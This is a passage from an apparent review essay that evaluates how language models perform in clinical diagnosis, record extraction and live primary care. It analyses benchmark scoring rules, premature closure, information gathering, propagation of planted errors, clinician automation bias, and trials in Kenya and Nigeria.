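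Neighbouring axes are 72° apart, so the triangle between two scores a and b has an area of ½ab sin 72°. The factor ½ sin 72° is the same in every triangle and cancels out, leaving the mean product of neighbouring scores:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

A model that scored 0.88 on every axis would get an overall score of 0.77 (0.88 × 0.88). The best score in the study, Grok 4's 0.78, therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 88%, not 78%.

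Rao and colleagues designed PrIME-LLM to reward balanced performance, but it does so only slightly. A model with perfect scores on four axes and 0.40 on the fifth also averages 0.88, and its PrIME-LLM score would be 0.76. The models' PrIME-LLM scores are more spread out than their overall accuracy (0.64–0.78 against 0.81–0.90), but mainly because PrIME-LLM multiplies scores together. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

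Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's summary of the study, reports that every model failed the differential more than 80% of the time. Under the formula, a model that scored 0.20 on the differential axis and 1 on the other four would get a PrIME-LLM score of 0.68. Several models scored higher, so partly correct answers must have earned some credit in PrIME-LLM while counting as failures in the failure rate.

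This lets us estimate how much of the gap comes from the exact-match rule. In a regression across all the models, accuracy was 21 points lower for differentials than for final diagnoses. Together with the regression's other differences and an average PrIME-LLM score of about 0.72, this implies that a typical model received about 73% of the credit for differentials and 94% for final diagnoses.

Models got fewer than 20% of differentials exactly right but more than 90% of final diagnoses, which suggests a gap of more than 70 points in failure rates. Requiring an exact match could make a smaller gap look this large. If a model got each of five parts of a differential right 73% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only about 21% of the time. The rule affects final diagnoses much less because they usually have fewer parts.

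The scoring rule therefore probably explains most of the reported gap, but about 21 points remain. Those points could reflect weaker reasoning, or the differential questions could have been harder because models had fewer facts when they answered them. Models then received more information regardless of their answers, so a poor differential didn't stop them from reaching the right final diagnosis. No doctors took the test, so we can't tell whether they would show the same gap.

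### Questions with images

Seven of the 18 multimodal models did significantly better on the vignette questions that came with images than on the text-only ones. The difference was 10 points for GPT-4.5, 9 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 6 to 8 for the other five. The remaining 11 models showed no significant difference.

This doesn't mean that these models interpret images better than text, because the questions with images were different from those without and may have been easier. The image questions also included the patient's history and earlier results, and models can often answer such questions without the image. The cases are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

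On CPC-Bench, models did worse on image tasks than on text tasks. CaBot scored 68% on the image tasks, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67%. But only 356 of the roughly 3,300 image questions asked the model for a differential diagnosis, which it had to make from the case's images and tables alone. The rest were multiple choice, and many included a description of the patient. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a model could draw up a differential from a scan.

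CaBot's accuracy also varied by type of image. Buckley and colleagues report 79% for skin conditions, 76% for microscope images, 58–67% for radiology and 58% for cardiology.

### Do models settle on one answer too early?

Rao and colleagues argue that the differentials are weak because models "collapse prematurely" onto one answer, while doctors keep several possibilities open. Doctors call this error premature closure. If it were the main problem, models' lists would usually be too short. But lists that are too long, such as the one that added sarcoidosis, also fail under the exact-match rule, so we can't tell from the failure rate which error is more common. Counting missed options and wrongly included ones separately would be a better test.

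Differentials are also a weakness on a benchmark with more forgiving scoring. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Partly correct answers earned half credit, and extra diagnoses lowered the score only if a list had more than ten entries and was more than twice as long as the reference list. Even so, every model scored lowest on the differential. The average was 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis and 58.8% for treatment.

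The reference lists might explain those scores, since a model earned no credit for a reasonable alternative that the specialists hadn't listed. Exact matching can't explain them. Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge that differential diagnosis was the most subjective part of the benchmark and that the model judge was less reliable on it, but they believe the models' weakness is real.

The same study also includes a more favourable result. A second model graded the written reasoning of 17 of the models on whether the differential was broad and well ordered, rather than comparing it with a list. The models earned 89% of the rubric's points for their differentials.

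The same grader found reasoning errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations. The most common types included premature closure, stopping the search after one plausible explanation, and sticking to a first impression. These errors were too rare to explain why the models lost more than half the points for differentials, unless the grader missed most of them.

Changes in diagnosis during a case are also weaker evidence of premature closure than they first appear. Each case had three rounds. Of the 323 diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, 66% were still wrong or incomplete in the third, but 51% of the 307 that were correct at first later became wrong or incomplete.

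But the answers also had to be more precise by the third round. In one case, models first diagnosed a bone marrow disorder and later acute myeloid leukaemia. Both answers were correct, but the second got only half credit because it left out the exact subtype and risk group. The share of diagnoses that were completely wrong fell from 17.0% in the first round to 11.6% in the third. Many apparent failures to revise a diagnosis were therefore failures to make it specific enough, which still matters because the subtype can determine treatment.

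In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested whether models commit to an answer too early. They removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and told five models to abstain if no option was right. The models still chose an answer on many of these questions, from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 81% for Claude Opus 4.7. A prompt that encouraged caution lowered the average rate from about 70% to 48%.

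This is good evidence that models answer when they should abstain, but it isn't evidence that their differentials are too short, because an exam question requires only one answer.

Models also answered HealthBench questions that lacked important information. They gave inappropriately specific advice 73–96% of the time when a vague question contained no sign of danger, compared with 5–36% when there were signs of urgency. The models therefore responded much better to obvious danger than to missing information.

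When a patient described recurrent hand tremors with little other detail, Grok 3 replied with a detailed differential diagnosis and interim advice. Handler and colleagues counted this as premature closure because the model should have prioritized a proper evaluation. Rao and colleagues apply the same idea to a differential that is too narrow, so a long differential can avoid premature closure by their standard but still count as premature closure by Handler and colleagues' standard.

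*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates these problems more clearly. A model may be too confident in a wrong diagnosis, answer despite low confidence because its training favours a response, or favour common diseases over other plausible ones. Better confidence estimates would help with the first problem, training to ask questions or abstain with the second, and wider coverage of possible diagnoses with the third.

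The evidence is strongest for the second problem. For the first and third, it would help to know which conditions models leave off their lists and how much confidence they assign to the ones they include.

### Newer models and the opposite ranking

In October 2026, a benchmark with newer models reversed the ranking from the vignette test. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, on 190 cases from the same journal series as CPC-Bench. Each model played up to five specialists, wrote an opinion as each one, then discussed the opinions and combined them in a final report.

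A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the 3,040 reports from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. The differential diagnosis scored 3 in 80.9% of reports. The final conclusion was the weakest part, scoring 0 or 1 in 62.8% of reports.

The judge received the published diagnosis only when grading the final conclusion. It graded the differential on whether the suggestions were relevant and well ordered, with evidence for and against each and a way to tell them apart. A well-argued differential could therefore get full marks even if it omitted the patient's actual disease.

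The judge was also much less reliable when scoring final conclusions than when scoring differentials. In validation cases, its scores differed from physicians' by an average of 1.67 points on the 0–3 scale for conclusions and 0.56 for differentials. Giving every conclusion a 1.5 would have been more accurate, since no score could then be off by more than 1.5 points. The high scores for differentials are therefore better supported than the low scores for conclusions, although the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded its own reports.

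Discussion between the simulated specialists hardly changed the differentials. In the version where models followed a fixed structure, the average score rose from 2.74 to 2.77 after discussion. There was little room for improvement on this scale, so a harder test might show a larger effect.

The tests also differed in how hard the final diagnosis was. In the vignette test, models received most of the facts of a teaching case and then chose from given options. In AI Consilium, they had to name the disease themselves in cases chosen for their difficulty. So whether the differential or the final diagnosis looks harder depends on the cases and the scoring rule as well as the models.

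### Asking for the missing facts

Most of these evaluations give the model whatever facts are available at each stage. In practice, a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and the differential guides those decisions. For example, a doctor who hasn't thought of tuberculosis won't order a test for it.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much harder diagnosis becomes when a model has to gather the facts itself. The study used the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain, all of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The table shows the accuracy of three models based on Llama 2.

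| Model | All facts supplied | Model had to request facts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 11.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 13.3 |

The models often gave a diagnosis before requesting basic information. WizardLM, for example, asked for a physical examination in only 64% of cases, although guidelines for all four diseases call for one. On a sample of 80 patients with all the facts supplied, clinicians averaged 89% accuracy and the best model 73%, according to *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine*, an account by one of the researchers. The clinicians didn't have to request information, so there is no human comparison for the harder task in which the models did.

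These models are far out of date, but the study's design is still useful because it tests the same models on the same diseases, both when they have to gather the information and when they are given it. The study also showed that presenting the same results in a different order could change the models' accuracy.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, ran a similar test with newer models and 42 diseases. DeepSeek-V3 reached the right diagnosis in 53.6% of cases, but its "full-path" accuracy was only 19.4%. It would be easy to conclude that its accuracy fell to 19.4% when it had to order tests. In fact, it had to order tests in both cases, and the two figures are different ways of scoring the same work:

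full-path score = (1 if the diagnosis is right, 0 if wrong) × (tests ordered correctly ÷ tests in the patient's record)

Suppose our patient's record contains 20 tests, and a model orders the six it needs and correctly diagnoses lung cancer. Its full-path score for her would be 6/20, or 0.30. A model could therefore diagnose every patient correctly and still have a low full-path score.

DeepSeek-V3 ordered only about 30% of the recorded tests. Some of the tests it skipped may have been important, but hospitals run many tests routinely, and the models were told to order tests only when necessary. A low score could therefore reflect either a careless investigation or an efficient one. A better measure would count only the tests that a panel of doctors considered necessary for each patient.

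Doctors did not do well on this task either. Four clinicians scored 23.5% on a small sample, higher than DeepSeek-V3 but lower than DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length, which scored 26.5%. The sample was too small to rank the three.

The blood-cancer benchmark provides the best recent evidence that models gather information poorly. Models could request one item per turn, such as a blood count, biopsy or genetic test, and commit to a diagnosis at any point. Braitsch and colleagues found that the models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the third, when genetic results that could affect treatment became available. Average requests per case fell from 7.5 in the first round to 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third.

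Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models may be better at both gathering facts and interpreting them, so this doesn't prove that asking for more would have improved a given model's score. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall.

It isn't clear why the models stopped requesting information. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that models perform worse in long conversations, and that training on complete cases doesn't teach them to look for missing facts. About 41% of requests returned no new information because they were invalid, too vague or too early, which may have made further requests less likely.

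Researchers could check the first explanation by starting a new conversation at the third round, with a short summary of the case so far. If models then requested more tests, the length of the conversation would be a likely cause.

### Which kind of differential diagnosis can models do?

Models are good at producing a plausible list of diagnoses that includes the right one if the written case contains enough evidence. They can also justify their suggestions well. Five internal medicine doctors compared CaBot's written differentials with those of the journal's experts on 22 cases, without knowing which was which, and rated CaBot's higher for overall quality, justification, citations and reader engagement.

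Models do worse at drawing up the list of possible diagnoses that a doctor needs early in a case, especially when they have to decide what information is missing. This list should cover the dangerous possibilities, leave out needless ones and lead to the right next test. How much worse they do is uncertain, because the two studies that rank the differential last did not compare models with doctors and may have penalised reasonable answers.

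A model can succeed at the first task and fail at the second. Suppose our patient's specialist plans to take the biopsy through a bronchoscope, a thin camera passed into the airways. The procedure can make the patient cough and spread tuberculosis if she has it, so when tuberculosis is possible, staff need to consider testing her sputum and taking precautions first. If a model correctly lists lung cancer first but omits tuberculosis, its list could put staff at risk.

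A fair test of the second task would give doctors and models the same early facts and record what each would do next. It would count missed dangerous conditions separately from unnecessary suggestions, and it would give credit for reasonable alternatives that weren't in the original answer key. It would also need current models. The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.6 Sol, and the study that tested it didn't require models to ask for missing facts.

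## Do errors in extraction and image reading carry through to diagnosis and care?

Suppose a model fills in our 63-year-old patient's registry form after her surgery, misses the cancer in her lymph node and enters stage IB instead of IIB. A second model copies that stage into her discharge summary, which her oncologist uses to decide on chemotherapy. Oncologists usually offer chemotherapy after surgery to patients with an involved node, but usually not to those with a 3.2 cm tumour and clear nodes. The error could therefore deprive her of a treatment that lowers the risk of the cancer coming back.

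A validation rule might catch the error first. If the model correctly entered N1 in the lymph node field, the rule would flag the conflict with stage IB. If the model entered N0, the two fields would agree, and only someone who checked the pathologist's report would notice the error.

A missed finding on a scan can be harder to correct than an extraction error. If a model overlooks a mass on the CT scan of a woman with a cough and drafts a normal report, the written record may contain nothing that contradicts it. Many later readers never open the image, so the error may not be corrected until the cough persists and a doctor orders another scan.

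### Errors that the record can correct

The audit of three AI scribes by Fox and colleagues includes errors of both kinds. One scribe attributed a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother, although the history section of the same note had it right. In another consultation, a patient recalled an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of about 7.7%, and the scribe recorded it as exactly 7.0%, a mistake that only a laboratory result would reveal. Since 7% is a common treatment target, a later reader could conclude that the patient's diabetes was under control.

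Automatic checks also need correct data to compare against. *CuraView* (2026) describes a system that compares statements with the patient's record. In one test, the developers changed "pneumonia" to "tuberculosis" and swapped one antibiotic for another. The system caught both changes because the diagnosis and drug fields still held the original values. If an extraction model had put tuberculosis in the diagnosis field, the same check would have supported the error.

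The wrong stage, "Stage IB", is hard for a checker to catch because the error shows only when the stage is compared with the node count elsewhere in the report. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), the best models rarely missed a single swapped term but often missed errors that required linking information across sentences.

Newer models can check work very well when the task is narrow. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested twelve models on medical physics calculations. Five, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, detected at least 96.7% of planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct calculations. Most of the planted errors were large, so smaller ones might be harder to catch.

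Even these rates could produce many false alarms where errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calculations are wrong, and a checker catches 97 of them but also flags 4% of the 9,900 correct ones. It would raise 493 alarms, about four in five of them false, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

In the Finnish records study, about 3% of answers had an extraction error that could matter if nobody caught it. An automatic grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers as wrong. An oncologist reviewed those 78 and found that 48 had clinically significant errors, 15 had insignificant errors and 15 were correct. The true share could be slightly higher if the grader missed some errors. The oncologist did not assess whether the errors affected patients.

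### Planting a wrong fact

The most direct way to test whether models pass errors on is to plant an error in a patient's record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) did this with the records of 300 hospital patients. A model rewrote a passage in each record, then made a second version that added an unsupported diagnosis as an open possibility. In our patient's record, the addition might be "pulmonary embolism not excluded".

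Other models then summarised the hospital stay from each version of the record. The team counted a diagnosis as carried forward only if it appeared in the summary of the altered version and not in the summary of the unaltered one.

| Model writing the summary | Diagnosis often seen with the patient's main disease | Diagnosis rarely seen with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Five other open-weight models | 5.8–31.2% | 2.5–23.9% |

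The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% stated it as confirmed. But the experiment covered only one step, and a possible diagnosis could still end up stated as fact after several rounds of copying.

The rates don't show how often models detected the error. A hospital summary leaves out most of the record, so a model may drop a planted diagnosis without detecting that it is wrong. The length of the addition also mattered. When a different model wrote shorter additions, Gemma carried forward only 10.2% and 8.3% of them.

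A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. The sample is too small to estimate the rate of harm reliably, but it shows that a hedged error can matter. Standard measures of summary quality didn't detect the problem.

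AI text that looks accurate can also make later summaries somewhat less accurate as it builds up in a patient's record. Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes until they made up half of each record. This lowered the accuracy rating of the final summary by 0.47 on a five-point scale, compared with adding the same amount of copied human text. The cause seems to be the content of the AI summaries rather than their wording, because having a model reword copied notes had almost no effect. The records predate language models and the inserted text was artificial, so the effect may differ in real hospital records.

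Models repeat planted facts much more often when the case is short and the fact is prominent. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 invented cases, each with one fabricated test, sign or disease, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). The team counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the fabrication. A follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), repeated the test with GPT-5.

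| Model | Elaborated on or adopted the fabrication | With a prompt designed to prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o by default but much better with the warning. It could evidently flag most of the fabrications but usually didn't unless warned. A warning might also make a model flag facts that are unusual but true, so a hospital would need to test the warning on unaltered cases as well.

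These results probably overstate how easily a model would notice an ordinary extraction error. A model can recognise that serum neurostatin doesn't exist, but stage IB is a real stage and plausible for our patient. On the other hand, the fabricated detail was more prominent in these cases than a single field would be in a long record.

Whether a false statement misleads a model also depends on its source. A larger study in The Lancet Digital Health tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that errors in realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media conversations. This is a concern because extraction errors are likely to end up in discharge notes. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and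 misinformation* reports that GPT-4o was the least susceptible and that models trained for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. The study didn't measure effects on patients.

### When clinicians see the wrong answer

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence on wrong image readings. In their experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image is for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

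| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions may have raised scores and caused some of the difference, so the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. The suggestions were simulated, not generated by a language model, whose fluent explanations might make wrong advice more convincing or easier to check.

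*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output.

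Doctors given the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the whole drop came from the three altered cases, their accuracy on those would have been about 62%. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician, so some may never have seen the errors. The course didn't prevent the drop, and because every doctor had taken it, the trial can't show whether it made the drop smaller.

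Specialists did better in a cardiology trial of AMIE, Google's medical AI system. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. One response described a heart MRI abnormality that was not explicitly mentioned in the MRI findings. The researchers found that cardiologists working with AMIE caught most of the invented content and made fewer errors overall. AMIE also corrected itself when the cardiologists questioned something it had invented.

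These results are compatible with those of the Pakistani trial, where the errors were serious and introduced deliberately. Many of AMIE's errors were mild. A cardiologist can also check an invented MRI finding against the written findings, but disproving a wrong diagnosis may take much more work.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that trainees and non-specialists follow wrong advice more often. Showing the reasons for an AI recommendation doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. The best-supported protections are therefore experience and a quick way to check the source, such as the exact quotations that SIFTING attaches to each extracted value. No trial described here tested whether such quotations make clinicians reject more errors.

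In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggested diagnoses helped less-experienced doctors but not specialists, and the gains were much smaller when the suggestions were biased. Less-experienced doctors may therefore be the most likely to benefit from a model and the least able to tell when it is wrong.

### Models in live care

Three studies from 2025 tested language models during real visits to clinics in Kenya and Nigeria. Two were at Penda Health, a network of Kenyan clinics where most patients see clinical officers, who train for fewer years than doctors. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the record as the officer typed. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. The officer had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

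In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with odds from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool.

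The trial also counted a model's errors in live use, which is rare. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, 4% neutral and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Most of the advice was sound, so the more common problem was probably that officers didn't follow good advice. The overall figures don't show how often they followed the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts.

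An earlier study at Penda found larger benefits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The last two columns below are approximations calculated from the published results.

| Type of error by the clinical officer | Relative reduction with AI | Reduction in percentage points | Error rate without AI |
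|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 8.8 | 28% |
| Tests | 10% | 3.6 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 5.5 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7.2 | 55% |

However, the raters saw only the records, and the tool prompted officers to write fuller ones, which can make the same care look better. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

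In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers in Nigeria wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined each patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the model's advice never affected a patient's care. The physician later rated both plans without being told which was which.

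Academic physicians, who read only the notes, rated the original and revised plans for 59 of the patients. By their ratings, the revisions reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. By the ratings of the physicians who had examined those patients, the reduction was only 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. The ratings may have differed because the academic physicians knew more about long-term risks, especially from high blood pressure, or because the examining physicians knew things about the patients that weren't in the notes.

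The health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the model recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's. They followed about a third of the recommendations overall. They reported a model error in 0.5% of visits, yet 56% of them agreed in a final survey that the model's feedback had contained errors. Reporting an error required extra paperwork, which may explain the difference.

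Abaluck and colleagues also came closest to testing whether missing facts cause bad advice. When they gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

### Were the weak tasks in benchmarks also weak in the clinic?

These studies only partly answer this question, because they didn't score extraction, coding or differential diagnosis separately. They also used typed records rather than images, so they provide no evidence about image reading. A model's low score on staging or scans therefore can't be used to estimate how many patients would be harmed.

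Models seem to choose tests poorly in both settings. In benchmarks, they often stopped requesting information too early. In Nigeria, the model's feedback led health workers to order more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative or that the patient's symptoms didn't call for. It also led them to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests, but it didn't significantly increase the number of cases found of any of the three conditions.

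Language models were better at catching omissions in Kenya than benchmarks would suggest. Officers with AI Consult left out fewer important details of the patient's history, whereas model judges checking notes against transcripts missed most omissions. This may be because Penda's prompt included examples of what should trigger an alert, such as missing vital signs.

Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, and newer models may give better advice or make different mistakes. The effect on patients will still be hard to measure. Simulations based on the Kenyan trial suggest that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions.
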